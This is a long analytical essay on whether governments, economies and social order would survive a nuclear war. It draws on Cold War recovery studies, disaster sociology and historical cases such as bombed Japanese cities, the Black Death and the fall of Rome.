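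The most pessimistic study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987, modelled an attack on the US energy industry with 240 weapons totalling about 110 megatons. In the model, fuel shortages spread to transport and other industries, most of the population starved, and the survivors lived at a near-medieval level for decades. Dresch and Baum had earlier assumed more than four times the explosive power and found recovery within nine years. The results differ mainly because the later model let a shortage in one industry stop production in others, as real shortages do, and because the attack targeted the industries that all the others depend on.

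According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the FEMA study *Managing the U.S. Economy in a Post-Attack Environment* (1979), by Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner, examined whether collapse follows automatically from the damage or whether management can prevent it. The study concluded that the surviving factories might not be enough if governments did not fix the failures in their own management. This supports the idea that institutions matter independently of physical capital, but a model that includes a term for good management will tend to show that it helps.

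Government analysts could count deaths and destroyed targets, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that they had not yet even "properly formulated for analysis" the problem of national recovery.

### Newer research on a more connected world

Researchers have made little progress on that problem since. Stoutland and colleagues count more than 30 studies of the economic effects of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, and only a few in the decades since. The economy those studies described has largely disappeared. Companies now hold small stocks and rely on frequent deliveries, and about 70% of international trade involves supply chains that cross several borders. The major financial centres of New York, London, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Seoul are in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on American ones for protection.

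Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (October 2026) that modern food, water, energy, trade and financial systems are efficient but not resilient. On this view, even a limited nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices, cut off water and power, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. Ritchie draws on research into systemic risk, which Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues describe as how small local shocks can spread through a connected world while slow stresses weaken its ability to cope. He concludes that governments should prepare for the consequences of a nuclear war as well as try to prevent one.

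The National Academies committee broadly agrees that shocks would spread, but adds that the links that carry a shortage from one country to another can also carry relief. After the floods of 2022 displaced 6.4 million Pakistanis, foreign governments and agencies promised more than $1.7 billion in aid. Whether such links do more harm than good depends on how many of the connected countries are still functioning, so the same trade routes could help on balance after a small regional war but do harm after a war between the United States and Russia.

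The committee did not try to quantify any of these effects. Most economic models assume that supply and demand stay near balance and that people adjust gradually, so they are badly suited to a week in which ports, power stations and markets all close. Nobody knows at what point several failures together would bring down a society. The committee therefore did not develop social scenarios to match its four war scenarios.

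Because data on industry were scarce, Blouin and colleagues (2024) looked for historical cases in which a country's industry suffered heavy destruction, measured how much its output fell, and extrapolated to a nuclear war, as one of the co-authors explains in *April 2026 Updates* (2026). Real cases are a better guide than an economist's assumption about how quickly factories adjust. But countries bombed in the past usually had a government that could move machines and workers, or foreign suppliers that could replace what they had lost. If a nuclear war removed both, output would probably fall further than the historical pattern implies.

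### Plans to keep a government alive

Many governments have plans to survive an attack on their capital. In the United States, the presidency passes down a fixed list from the vice-president through two leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and one member of the cabinet stays away when the others gather for the president's annual address. The government kept a bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for about thirty years, until a newspaper exposed it in 1992. Cold War Britain planned to divide itself into regions, each under a commissioner with almost unlimited powers, so that the country would still have a government if London were lost.

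Such plans work best against a single strike with some warning. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach Washington, and one from a submarine off the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that national officials would reach their shelters if they had warning, but expected state and local officials to have less success. That is a serious weakness, because local officials run the parts of government that people see most, including the police, the water supply and the ration shops.

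Legislatures are harder to replace than presidents. The US Constitution allows only voters to fill empty seats in the House of Representatives, and a 2005 law requires elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant. A state without power, postal services or an electoral roll would probably struggle to meet that deadline. A surviving president might then legally govern for months without a functioning legislature.

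The plans also have to deal with money. In 1980, during an exercise called REX-80 ALPHA, officials practised running the government after a nuclear attack. Clinton St. Quarterly (1985) describes economists inside a hollowed-out mountain in northern Virginia trying to write a post-attack tax policy. Official policy was to share war losses fairly across the economy without guaranteeing individuals against them, but nobody was sure what that meant. One Treasury planner, Gary Robbins, thought the government had to protect banks that had lent money on real assets. The economic case for this is good, since a country needs lenders to rebuild. But a family that had lost its house and still owed the mortgage would probably find the policy hard to accept, and the government would need such families to obey it.

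A continuity plan can specify who has the legal right to give orders. This could well prevent a civil war like the one that destroyed the old order in Merrow, where four generals all claimed that right. But a government would still need electricity to transmit its orders and food to reward the people who follow them, and a plan cannot supply either.

### Attacked countries and cut-off countries

In a heavily attacked country, government, trade and social order could all begin to fail on the same day. Institutions that can run without central support would have the best chance of surviving, such as town councils, hospitals, farming cooperatives, religious congregations, and military units with their own fuel and radios. National banks, the central tax office and the higher courts would have the worst chance. Armies would still have food, vehicles and discipline when others had lost them, and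 a local commander could use these to keep a civilian government going or to replace it.

A country that no bomb hits would still have its ministers, judges, police and land registry immediately after the war. Its trouble would start with fuel, payments and credit. Imports would stop arriving and exporters would have no customers. The country might also lose its foreign reserves, because central banks keep much of them as deposits and government bonds in the United States, Europe and other rich economies. A government that imports grain to sell cheap bread at home could run out of grain and be unable to buy more, because it would have no export income and the bank holding its reserves would no longer exist.

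Ingram (2024), in *How would humans react to nuclear catastrophe?*, warns that societies in the southern hemisphere might also "implode". He notes that at least 70% of world trade is in or with the North, about 60% of the world's servers are in the United States, and the Euro-Atlantic countries and China produce over half of the world's output. Leaders in unharmed countries might have to govern without television, internet or a functioning economy. The South is exposed to these losses, but they wouldn't necessarily cause collapse. A country can lose most of its foreign trade and still keep its courts. The share of servers in the United States also matters less than whether a country keeps copies of its tax and bank records at home, which would cost very little to arrange.

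New Zealand is the usual test case, because it is remote and has no nuclear weapons. A 2024 policy brief by the Toda Peace Institute, which Stoutland and colleagues summarise, found that lost trade and finance, scarce energy and failing digital systems would together severely strain even the most resilient societies. But New Zealand gets most of its electricity from dams, geothermal steam and wind, and grows far more food than it eats. Its government could compensate people with food and electricity while it worked out how to ration diesel. A poor country with large food imports and a distrusted government would have a much harder time, and many more people live in such countries than in ones like New Zealand.

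The main advantage of unattacked countries is time. An attacked government has to act within hours, with most of its communications down, while an unattacked government cut off from imports would have weeks or months before stocks ran out. It could use that time to freeze debts, reserve fuel for farms and explain what it was doing. Some such governments would fail anyway, especially if food trade stopped and a nuclear winter ruined their own harvests. But the war would become a civilisational reset only if many of these states failed slowly, even though their leaders and records had survived.

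### Whether people would turn on each other

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that survivors help one another, whereas films about the aftermath of a nuclear war tend to assume that people without police become looters and killers. The US Office of Civil Defense paid for much of the early research because it wanted to know how civilians would behave after a nuclear attack. From the 1950s onwards, researchers such as Charles Fritz and Enrico Quarantelli interviewed people after tornadoes, earthquakes, explosions and floods. They found that panic was rare and that looting was much less common than rumours of it. Neighbours did most of the early rescue work, strangers arrived with food and tools, and people formed new groups to do what the authorities were not doing.

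This finding has held up well across many countries, and it is evidence against any model in which social order breaks down as soon as the power fails. It also suggests that officials could do harm if they expected a riot and sent soldiers to guard shops instead of delivering water.

The best-known exception is the Caribbean island of St Croix, which Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989. The storm damaged most of the buildings and left the local government and police barely functioning. Large-scale looting followed, and some police officers reportedly joined in. The island was isolated, and residents could not tell when help would come. American troops arrived within days, and order returned.

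Quarantelli later distinguished disasters, which damage part of a community whose neighbours then help, from catastrophes. In a catastrophe, most buildings and services are out of action, local officials cannot do their jobs, and neighbouring towns cannot help because they have been hit too. Almost all the evidence for cooperation comes from disasters. A large nuclear war would be a catastrophe across whole countries, and its survivors would not have the rest of their country to help them, as Hiroshima's did. Ingram mentions that trains were running into Hiroshima again within three days, partly because people did not understand radiation. He expects that tens of millions would flee from it today.

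Hunger also affects people differently from a flood. In 1980, the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared accounts of famine and described three stages. At first, people become more active and share more. As the shortage continues, they share only with close relatives and friends. In the last stage, even families may stop sharing. Similarly, in an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy volunteers lived on roughly half their normal food for six months. They lost about a quarter of their weight, thought constantly about food, and became irritable, withdrawn and uninterested in group decisions. Unlike survivors of a nuclear winter, these men had chosen to take part, were in no danger and knew when it would end.

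The Minnesota result also suggests that mass absence from work is more likely than mass violence to bring down a government. Starving people have little energy for revolution, but they may stop coming to work, and a ration office can close for lack of clerks.

The National Academies committee expects a nuclear crisis to bring more panic and hoarding than the Covid pandemic did, but says people's responses could deepen the damage or limit it. Communities with strong social ties, trusted authorities and some reserves would do better. This is sensible, although people who trust their authorities before a war may not still trust them after two failed harvests.

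Cooperation between neighbours does not necessarily preserve the state. Ingram suspects that communities that still had resources would put their own survival first, perhaps even to their own detriment. The people of a valley might organise a night watch, issue vouchers for work and share their grain fairly, but refuse to send any to the starving city downstream. By the standards of disaster sociology, they would be behaving well. But if the national government could not reach them for several years, the night watch would become their police and the vouchers their currency, and the old institutions would have lost control of the valley without any violence.

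## What do past wars, plagues and collapses show?

Most of the losses that a nuclear war would combine have occurred in past disasters, but seldom all in the same place. Air raids flattened Japanese cities, but the country kept its civil service. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans but left most of their laws in force. The western Roman Empire collapsed politically, but most of its people went on farming.

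Bombed cities usually recovered within about twenty years, and Europe's kingdoms survived the plague. Recovery took centuries after the fall of Rome and after the Greek palaces burned in the Bronze Age, and it produced different institutions. Losing political order seems to have had longer-lasting effects than losing buildings or even people. But all these societies had advantages that survivors of a global war might lack.

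### Bombed cities in Japan

In the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, 2.2 million in all, and killed about 300,000 people. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested whether the raids had permanently changed the relative sizes of Japan's cities. They used population figures for 303 cities, about 80% of which had suffered little or no bombing, and compared each city's growth after the war with its growth during it:

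growth 1947–1960 = (ρ − 1) × growth 1940–1947

Here ρ is the share of the wartime shock that remained in 1960. The multiplier (ρ − 1) is zero if the damage was permanent and −1 if cities regained everything they had lost. To separate the effect of the bombs from older trends, Davis and Weinstein predicted wartime growth from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

They estimated a multiplier of −1.05, which means the cities had fully recovered by 1960. When they allowed for each city's growth before the war, the multiplier was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so recovery took somewhat under twenty years. Government money for rebuilding made little difference.

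The recovery of Japan's bombed cities is weaker evidence about nuclear war than it first appears. In the average city with casualties, only about 1% of residents died, so much of the recovery consisted of refugees going home. Returning refugees cannot explain the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which lost far more people and still returned to their earlier growth trends. But the method compares cities with each other, so it would have shown no lasting damage even if every Japanese city had shrunk by half and stayed that way.

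*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) uses records for 174 city blocks to examine the recovery inside Hiroshima. The bomb killed about 140,000 of the city's 350,000 people by the end of 1945, including nearly everyone within a kilometre of the explosion. Within five years the ruined centre was again the city's main hub, despite rumours that nothing would grow there for 75 years. By 1955 Hiroshima had more people than in 1935. Residents did most of the rebuilding themselves, since the city provided only 3,000 public homes between 1945 and 1950.

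Takeda and Yamagishi built a model of Hiroshima in which people gain from living and working near others. The model could reproduce the city centre's recovery only if it included that gain, but it then also allowed an outcome in which the centre stayed empty because nobody expected anyone else to return. They suggest that people may have expected a recovery because the city had published a plan, the tram network was still there and pre-war owners kept their rights to the land. They cannot tell which of these mattered most, but all three depended on institutions or infrastructure that had survived the bomb.

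### Bombed districts in Vietnam and Laos

American aircraft dropped about 7.7 million tons of bombs and other ordnance on Indochina, more than three times the 2.15 million tons that the US Air Force used in the Second World War. About 70% of the ordnance dropped on Vietnam hit a tenth of its districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

Vietnam was already poor, so economists had reason to fear a poverty trap, in which people have too little left after feeding themselves to rebuild. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, express the condition for a trap as

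A·k^α ≤ (n + δ)·k + c

The left side is output per person, where k is capital per person, A is productivity and α measures how strongly output depends on capital. On the right, c is the least a person can live on, and (n + δ)·k is the investment needed to keep up with population growth (n) and wear (δ). Suppose a household needs 90 sacks of rice to eat and 5 to replace worn tools. With a harvest of 100 sacks it can slowly get richer, but if bombing cuts the harvest to 92, it can't replace all its worn tools and gets poorer every year.

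Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts in Vietnam. Because generals do not choose targets at random, they used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border that foreign diplomats had drawn between North and South Vietnam in 1954, to isolate differences in bombing unrelated to local prospects. They estimated that average bombing, compared with none, raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 41%. The plausible range ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. They also found no lasting damage to electricity, literacy or population density. In a 2023 corrigendum, they reported that they had placed districts about two degrees too far north, but that correcting this changed the results only modestly.

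The state probably helped. Between 1981 and 1985, the more heavily bombed provinces received about 31% more state investment per person than the others. In the model, a government can rescue a poor country by lifting one district out of the trap and using its surplus to help the next. This requires a government that still works and at least one district with a surplus.

Miguel and Roland acknowledge that comparing districts cannot show how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole. They also warn that countries whose institutions collapsed, such as Somalia, rarely collect the data needed for a study like theirs, so places that recovered may be overrepresented in research. Extreme damage may also have longer-lasting effects, since Quang Tri still had high poverty rates in 1999.

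Neighbouring Laos recovered less well. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) found that areas heavily bombed between 1964 and 1975 were still poorer almost fifty years later. Unexploded bombs remained in the fields, and the Laotian state had less capacity to rebuild than the Vietnamese one.

### Collapse without bombs

In 1963, the economist Jack Hirshleifer surveyed historical disasters in *Disaster and Recovery*, a study for the US Air Force by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He found that societies were surprisingly resilient, especially when property was fairly secure and governments avoided general price controls, according to *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023) from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank. The Fraser Institute presents the study as support for its own views.

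Hirshleifer uses Hamburg as an example of a local disaster. The 1943 firebombing destroyed about half the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Main-line trains ran again within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. The rest of Germany took in evacuees and kept the railways running.

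When a disaster affects a whole society, the damage can spread through the exchange of food for manufactured goods. Hirshleifer describes the process in an article for the online economics library Econlib. A government facing a food shortage caps food prices to keep the cities calm. Farmers then deliver less, because the money they receive buys little. Townspeople turn to barter and black markets or leave for the countryside. As factories lose workers, they make fewer goods for farmers to buy. If the government sends soldiers to seize crops, farmers may plant less the next year.

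Russia went through most of these stages between 1917 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized harvests and tried to abolish markets. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people, and industrial output fell to about a fifth of its 1913 level. In 1921 the government replaced seizures with a tax and legalised private trade. By 1923 industrial output was 75% above its 1920 level, but still only about 36% of its 1913 level. The end of the civil war must also have helped, though Hirshleifer points out that the economy kept shrinking after the Bolsheviks won.

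Britain's wartime rationing combined price controls with better diets for the poor, which seems to contradict his argument. It may have worked because the government paid farmers in money they could still spend. After a nuclear war, officials who wanted grain might have to offer diesel, tools or medicine instead.

Hirshleifer concluded in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery from a nuclear war. *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* was less optimistic. In it, he argued that the social and political effects of bombing might outweigh the material ones, because survivors could leave useful resources idle or misuse them. He doubted that a national economy could support its damaged parts after an attack with a hundred thermonuclear weapons. He thought the main precedents for the disruption of an entire society were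 revolutions and military occupations.

### New institutions under occupation

Germany and Japan lost their governments when they were defeated in 1945, and foreign armies oversaw the creation of new ones. In Japan, American officials drafted a constitution in about a week in February 1946. Parliament adopted it with changes, and it took effect in May 1947. Under it, the emperor became a symbol rather than a sovereign, and Japan gave up the right to wage war. A land reform reduced the share of farmland worked by tenants from almost half to about a tenth. The occupiers governed through Japan's existing civil service, so officials who had served the empire did much of the work of dismantling it.

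West Germany reused much of the old German state despite a drastic change of regime. German politicians wrote its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, and many of them had held office before the Nazis took power. The civil code of 1900 remained in force, and many judges and officials who had served Hitler stayed in their posts.

The economy took longer to start recovering than the later "miracle" suggests. In the American zone, the official food ration was as low as 1,040 calories a day in April 1947. In June 1948 the western occupiers introduced a new currency and cut the money supply by 93%, while Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy, began lifting price controls. Goods returned to the shops almost overnight. The Fraser Institute recounts that local rail traffic fell to less than 40% of its previous volume, a sign that people no longer had to travel to farms to barter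 for food. But shopkeepers had been hoarding stock until they could sell it for money that would hold its value, and the historian Werner Abelshauser has argued that industry was already recovering in 1947, as workers repaired the railways.

East Germany began with the same language, laws and recent history as West Germany, but the Soviet occupiers installed a one-party state and a planned economy. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm found that bombed West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while East German cities followed a different path. The victors who occupied each half of the country influenced its new institutions more than the amount of damage did.

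The postwar occupations of Japan and Germany were not civilisational resets, because the occupiers had working governments at home and supplied troops, food and credit. Japan had lost about 4% of its people in the war and Germany about a tenth, far smaller shares than a large nuclear war might kill. Both countries also had some experience of elected parliaments before the war, which matters for whether democracy would return after a wider collapse.

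### The Black Death

From 1347 to 1353, plague killed between a third and 60% of Europe's people, or roughly 25 to 50 million, but left houses, ploughs and books intact.

England in these years resembles Tarsia, the invented country that loses half its people and keeps its constitution. The plague killed two archbishops of Canterbury in the summer of 1349, and the Church appointed a third. Parliament missed some sessions but met again in 1351. Royal courts reopened, heirs claimed their land, and the king soon resumed his war with France. Hirshleifer (1966), in *Disaster and Recovery: The Black Death in Western Europe*, examined the first decade after the plague and its possible effects over the following century. He concluded that a massive disaster need not lead to social collapse or a downward economic spiral.

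Population took much longer to recover than government did, partly because the plague kept returning. Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found that European towns took about two centuries, on average, to regain their pre-plague size. England's population did not reach its 1348 level again until the early seventeenth century.

The survivors eventually lived better. A simple equation for a farming economy shows why:

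Y = A × √(L × T)

Y is the harvest, L the number of workers, T the area of land and A the productivity of farming. If half the workers die and nothing else changes, the harvest falls by 29%, but the harvest per worker rises by 41%. In England, rising prices cancelled out the gain for a generation, but by the middle of the fifteenth century labourers' real wages had roughly doubled. A nuclear winter would also reduce A. If it cut A by 90% and half the workers died, each surviving worker would harvest only about 14% as much as before.

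The plague's effect on institutions is harder to establish. In England, a law of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level, but employers competing for scarce workers often broke it. By 1500 serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land and required them to work for him, had almost disappeared there. It grew harsher in eastern Europe, where a Polish law of 1496 severely limited peasants' right to leave their villages and Russia removed the time limit on recapturing runaway serfs in 1649.

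Labour scarcity alone cannot explain this divergence, because it gives workers more bargaining power but also gives landowners more reason to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a society cannot at the same time have plentiful free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does no farm work. If land is plentiful, peasants who are free to leave will farm for themselves, so landlords can live off their labour only by preventing them from leaving.

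The historian Robert Brenner (1976) attributed the difference to political power. Western villages had long traditions of acting together against their lords, while many eastern villages were newer and more dependent on the lords who had founded them. Other historians emphasise that western towns offered runaways work and protection, or that eastern landowners profited from exporting grain through the Baltic. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson combine these ideas in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), arguing that the plague magnified small existing differences.

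The harshest eastern laws came 150 to 300 years after the plague, which is a problem for every account that gives it a leading role. Using ancient pollen, Adam Izdebski and colleagues found in 2022 that farming kept expanding in parts of Poland during the plague years, which suggests that fewer people died there. The plague was probably one cause among several. Still, the same broad shock preceded greater freedom in one region and greater coercion in another.

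### The fall of palaces and empires

Around 1200 BC, fire destroyed most of the palaces from which rulers governed Mycenaean Greece. The Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and the Syrian port of Ugarit burned and never recovered. Archaeologists still debate how much drought, earthquakes, invasion, rebellion and broken trade routes contributed.

Greece is a clear case of recovery with different institutions. The palaces' script disappeared with the clerks who had used it to record sheep, oil and bronze. Greeks did not write again for about 400 years, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people whose cities had come through the crisis fairly well. The word for the palace king, *wanax*, dropped out of political use, and *basileus*, which had meant a minor local official, came to mean "king", presumably because such officials still had some authority after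 the palaces fell. When large political communities returned, they were organised as city-states rather than around palaces.

The western Roman Empire broke up more gradually, over most of the fifth century. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people at its height to a few tens of thousands in the sixth century, and no western European city reached a million until London did in about 1800. In Britain, people stopped using coins and making pottery on a wheel within a few decades of the end of Roman rule.

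Some Roman institutions outlasted the western empire. Bishops often took over the work of town officials, and new kings used Roman law for their Roman subjects. The eastern empire survived for another thousand years. In the sixth century its lawyers compiled the old law into a single collection, and teachers in Bologna began using it again around 1100. An institution that is written down can therefore return after centuries of disuse if somebody keeps a copy and later readers want it.

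In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity (specialised jobs, ranks and organisations). He argues that societies add complexity to solve problems, and that each addition takes resources. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less for the same resources. Eventually a society has no reserves for the next crisis, and many of its members would be better off without the upper layers of organisation.

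Rome fits this account quite well. Conquest paid for itself while there were rich neighbours left to conquer, but defending the conquered land cost more and more. Emperors reduced the silver in the main coin from nearly pure to under 5% by about AD 270, and later raised taxes so far that some farmers abandoned their land. The theory does not easily explain why the equally complex eastern empire survived, although the east was richer and easier to defend. A nuclear war would differ from Tainter's cases because it could destroy organisations that were still worth much more than the resources they used.

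In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), existential risk researcher Luke Kemp examines more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling energy and labour. Goliaths grew where rulers could seize stored grain, monopolise weapons and prevent people from leaving. Kemp argues that growing inequality makes them fragile, because elites fight each other and extract more from everyone else. Ordinary people sometimes gain when a Goliath falls. For example, skeletons suggest that people in the former western Roman Empire grew taller after Rome fell.

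The skeletons are evidence that not every collapse is a disaster for everyone, but they have at least two possible explanations. People may have benefited from lighter taxes, or there may have been fewer of them, with more land and cattle each, as after the Black Death. We can also learn little from average height about those who died in the wars and famines along the way.

Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and in 2007 the economist Peter Leeson found that most measures of welfare had improved since the last years of the dictatorship. But Somalis also received foreign aid, and money from relatives abroad. Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be much worse than ancient ones, because today's rulers have nuclear weapons and few people could go back to farming.

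### The cold years after 536

Large volcanic eruptions in 536, 540 and 547 cooled the Northern Hemisphere by dimming the sun, much as soot would in a nuclear winter. Temperatures fell by about 1°C in less than a decade, according to *Climate and social change at the start of the Late Antique Little Ice Age* (Peregrine, 2020). The standard simulation with 5 Tg of soot produces slightly more cooling, 1.25°C globally, but the sixth-century cold lasted longer. *Late Antique Little Ice Age underpinned unrest and upheaval in Europe and Asia* (Morton, 2016) describes research that dates the cold from 536 to about 600 and links it to famine, plague and political turmoil.

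Peter Peregrine, an archaeologist, found a link between cooling and social disruption, but some societies changed little despite severe cooling and others changed dramatically after slight cooling. In *Social resilience to nuclear winter* (2021), he compared 20 societies to find out why. He argues that broad political participation was a key source of resilience because it created ties between communities and organisations that could then help each other.

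This is the closest historical test of how institutions cope with a sudden loss of sunlight, and its result is plausible. But 20 societies are too few to separate the effect of participation from the effects of wealth, geography and luck, and archaeologists have to infer participation from traces such as the layout of public buildings. The eastern Roman Empire, an autocracy, is a partial counterexample. The University of Arizona's *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today* cites it as a successful adaptation, though the region was also getting more winter rain.

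The early Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest fit Peregrine's argument better. According to The Swaddle's *How an Ancient Society Found a Way to Thrive*, they moved closer together after the cooling and replaced kinship-based organisation with wider forms of cooperation. They survived by changing their institutions, so a resilient society does not always keep the institutions it had.

### What the survivors had left

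Each of these societies rebuilt from something that the disaster had spared.

| Case | Main loss | What remained | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Buildings; many lives in Hiroshima | Civil service, land titles, farms, foreign aid | Under 20 years for relative city size |
| Vietnam | Buildings, farmland, millions of lives | A strong central state | About 25 years for the gap between districts |
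| West Germany and Japan | The ruling regime | Officials, legal codes, wealthy occupiers | 2 to 4 years for a new constitution |
| Black Death | A third to 60% of people | Crowns, courts, Church, farmland | About 200 years for town populations |
| Mycenaean Greece | Palaces and writing | Villages, local leaders, literate neighbours | About 400 years for writing |
| Western Roman Empire | Central state, large cities, long-distance trade | Farms, Church, the eastern empire | Centuries; a different order |

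Farming may be the largest difference between past societies and today's. Most medieval Europeans grew food, so a village could still feed itself if its government collapsed. In rich countries now, only a few per cent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Few people before 1800 had to rebuild the industries that supply these in order to eat, and whether survivors of a nuclear war could do so is a separate question.

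No outside aid came in the older cases, but the damage still did not reach everywhere. Greeks could learn an alphabet from the Phoenicians, and western scholars could study laws that the eastern empire had preserved. The sixth-century cold is the closest precedent for a shock that hit many societies at once, but it was mild compared with a severe nuclear winter, and it did not follow a war that had destroyed the largest economies within a week.

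Tainter also thought that, in a world full of competing states, a rival or an ally will normally take over or prop up one that fails, so a modern state cannot collapse alone. He concluded that the next collapse would have to be global. A large nuclear war is one of the few events that could disable enough states at once.

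## Would industrial civilisation be rebuilt, and how long would it take?

Survivors of a nuclear war would have a few weeks or months to start moving food and producing essentials before stocks ran out. Over the following generations, they or their descendants would have to rebuild the industries that make fuel, fertiliser and steel.

Most of the physical means of rebuilding industrial civilisation would probably survive, including metal, seeds, books and rivers for hydropower. It is less certain that people could organise themselves in time, pass on practical skills and keep doing science. If millions of people survived, eventual recovery seems more likely than not, but it could take anything from a few decades to several thousand years.

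### Using the stocks in time

The economist Sidney Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked what the resources left after an attack could support. This RAND study set a stricter test of viability than the Office of Technology Assessment did later. Output has to cover other urgent national needs as well as consumption and wear, and it has to do so permanently. The condition amounts to

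Y ≥ C + D + G

where Y is output, C is what people need to live, D is the cost of replacing whatever wears out, and G is the cost of the other urgent needs. Suppose C is 70, D is 20 and G is 10. A country that produces 85 can feed everyone and keep its hospitals open, so it may seem to be coping. But it has only 5 left for repairs that cost 20, so it will have fewer working lorries next year and will produce less.

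Winter estimated the most a country could produce with its surviving resources and technology, rather than what it would actually produce while disorganised. If that maximum is below what people need, no government can make the economy viable, and even if it is higher, actual production could still fall short. He also tentatively judged how heavy an attack would have to be to make viability unlikely in a country that had not prepared.

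These limits depend on how easily factories can do without their usual inputs. In another Cold War study, Wright and Smith first assumed that every industry still needed everything it had used before the war. The economy's effective capacity fell to zero, because some essential input was always missing. When they assumed that industries could manage without some of those inputs, almost all the surviving capacity was usable. Real factories would fall somewhere in between. Miller and Stratton, for example, recommended in 1980 that survivors build improvised refining units, which could supply diesel much sooner than repairing a full refinery would.

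Haaland, Chester and Wigner, in *Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack* (1976), studied the first weeks and months in detail at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They modelled an attack of 6,559 megatons, more than twice Rodriguez's figure for today's American and Russian arsenals combined. Most of the weapons exploded at ground level, which produces the most fallout. But the civil defence agency that commissioned the study told them to assume that people had already left the most dangerous areas and had adequate fallout shelters. Under the agency's plan, 89.6 million people would have moved, and about 90% of Americans would have been far from the blast and fire. The study's estimate of how many people survive depends largely on these assumptions.

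The main remaining danger was hunger. Grain stores could feed the whole country for several months to more than a year, depending on the season, but much of the grain was far from the evacuees. Tens of millions of people would face severe shortages unless large shipments began within two or three weeks.

Moving the grain would take less than 2% of the country's 1970 rail capacity, or less than 6% of its lorry capacity. The attack would stop about 80% of oil refining and nearly all the pipelines, but about two billion gallons of diesel and three billion of petrol would survive in tanks outside the main target areas, more than enough to move the grain by train and lorry. At least 60% of the trains and lorries would survive because their owners would have moved them during the crisis.

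Haaland and colleagues conclude that a strong federal government would be essential throughout, which is the least reliable part of their plan. Even if the grain, fuel and lorries survived, millions could starve because nobody with authority sent the lorries to the right places. Shortages of small items, such as dosimeters, which measure a person's radiation dose, could also cause delays. They estimate that shelters, farms and critical industries would need 12.2 million dosimeters, but the country had only 2.7 million. Without them, some people might refuse to leave their shelters even after hearing on the radio that it was safe.

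Better planning could make the task easier. Evacuating New York and Boston into New England would put huge numbers of people in a region with little grain, so the team suggested sending some of them to Ohio or Virginia instead.

The study covers only a few months and predates the research on nuclear winter. It estimates that fallout from an attack in June would destroy a third to a half of the year's crops, but it doesn't account for several cold summers in a row, when the same grain would have to last much longer.

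Three years later, the FEMA study *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* examined a longer list of obstacles, including late radiation effects, ecological damage, epidemics and economic breakdown. It found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but also no way to prove that recovery would happen. The main unknowns were how people would behave and whether they could restart a disorganised economy.

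### Skills that books leave out

Little research has looked beyond the first decade or so. Exceptions include Luisa Rodriguez's 2022 essay on technological stagnation after a collapse and Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). The hardest obstacle to measure is the loss of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside someone who already has it.

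In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that no team had succeeded using written descriptions alone, and that every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one. American weapons makers had a similar problem in the 2000s, when they tried to resume production of a classified warhead material called Fogbank. They had kept few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. They took years to discover that the original process had depended on an impurity that the modern one removed.

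Survivors would need pumps, ploughs, soap, electric motors and simple engines rather than lasers or warheads. Their great-grandparents' generation made these things with far less equipment. Survivors could also take apart millions of broken examples, and could see fairly clearly from a burnt-out motor how to wind a new one. Above all, they would know that these things were possible, whereas James Watt could not have been sure that steam engines would one day drive ships and trains.

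A more serious difficulty is the limited time for passing on skills. The Office of Technology Assessment expected survivors of an all-out attack to be disproportionately rural and short of some key industrial skills. A 40-year-old machinist who survived might have 30 years to train others. If the machinist had to spend all of them growing food, the skill could die out while printed manuals were still readable. Digital manuals would become unreadable sooner, because most hard drives fail within a decade or two and are useless without a computer.

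### Fuel and metal

Earlier generations took the coal, oil and ore that were easiest to reach. The first commercial American oil well struck oil at about 21 metres in 1859, whereas many new wells are several kilometres deep. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead suggests that if science stalled for long enough, people might burn nearly all the remaining fossil fuels before finding replacements. That could make it much harder to industrialise again.

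The problem is less severe for coal. In Wyoming, miners still dig seams tens of metres thick from open pits, and people with simple equipment could do the same on a small scale. But most survivors would live far from such seams and would need a railway or a river to transport the coal.

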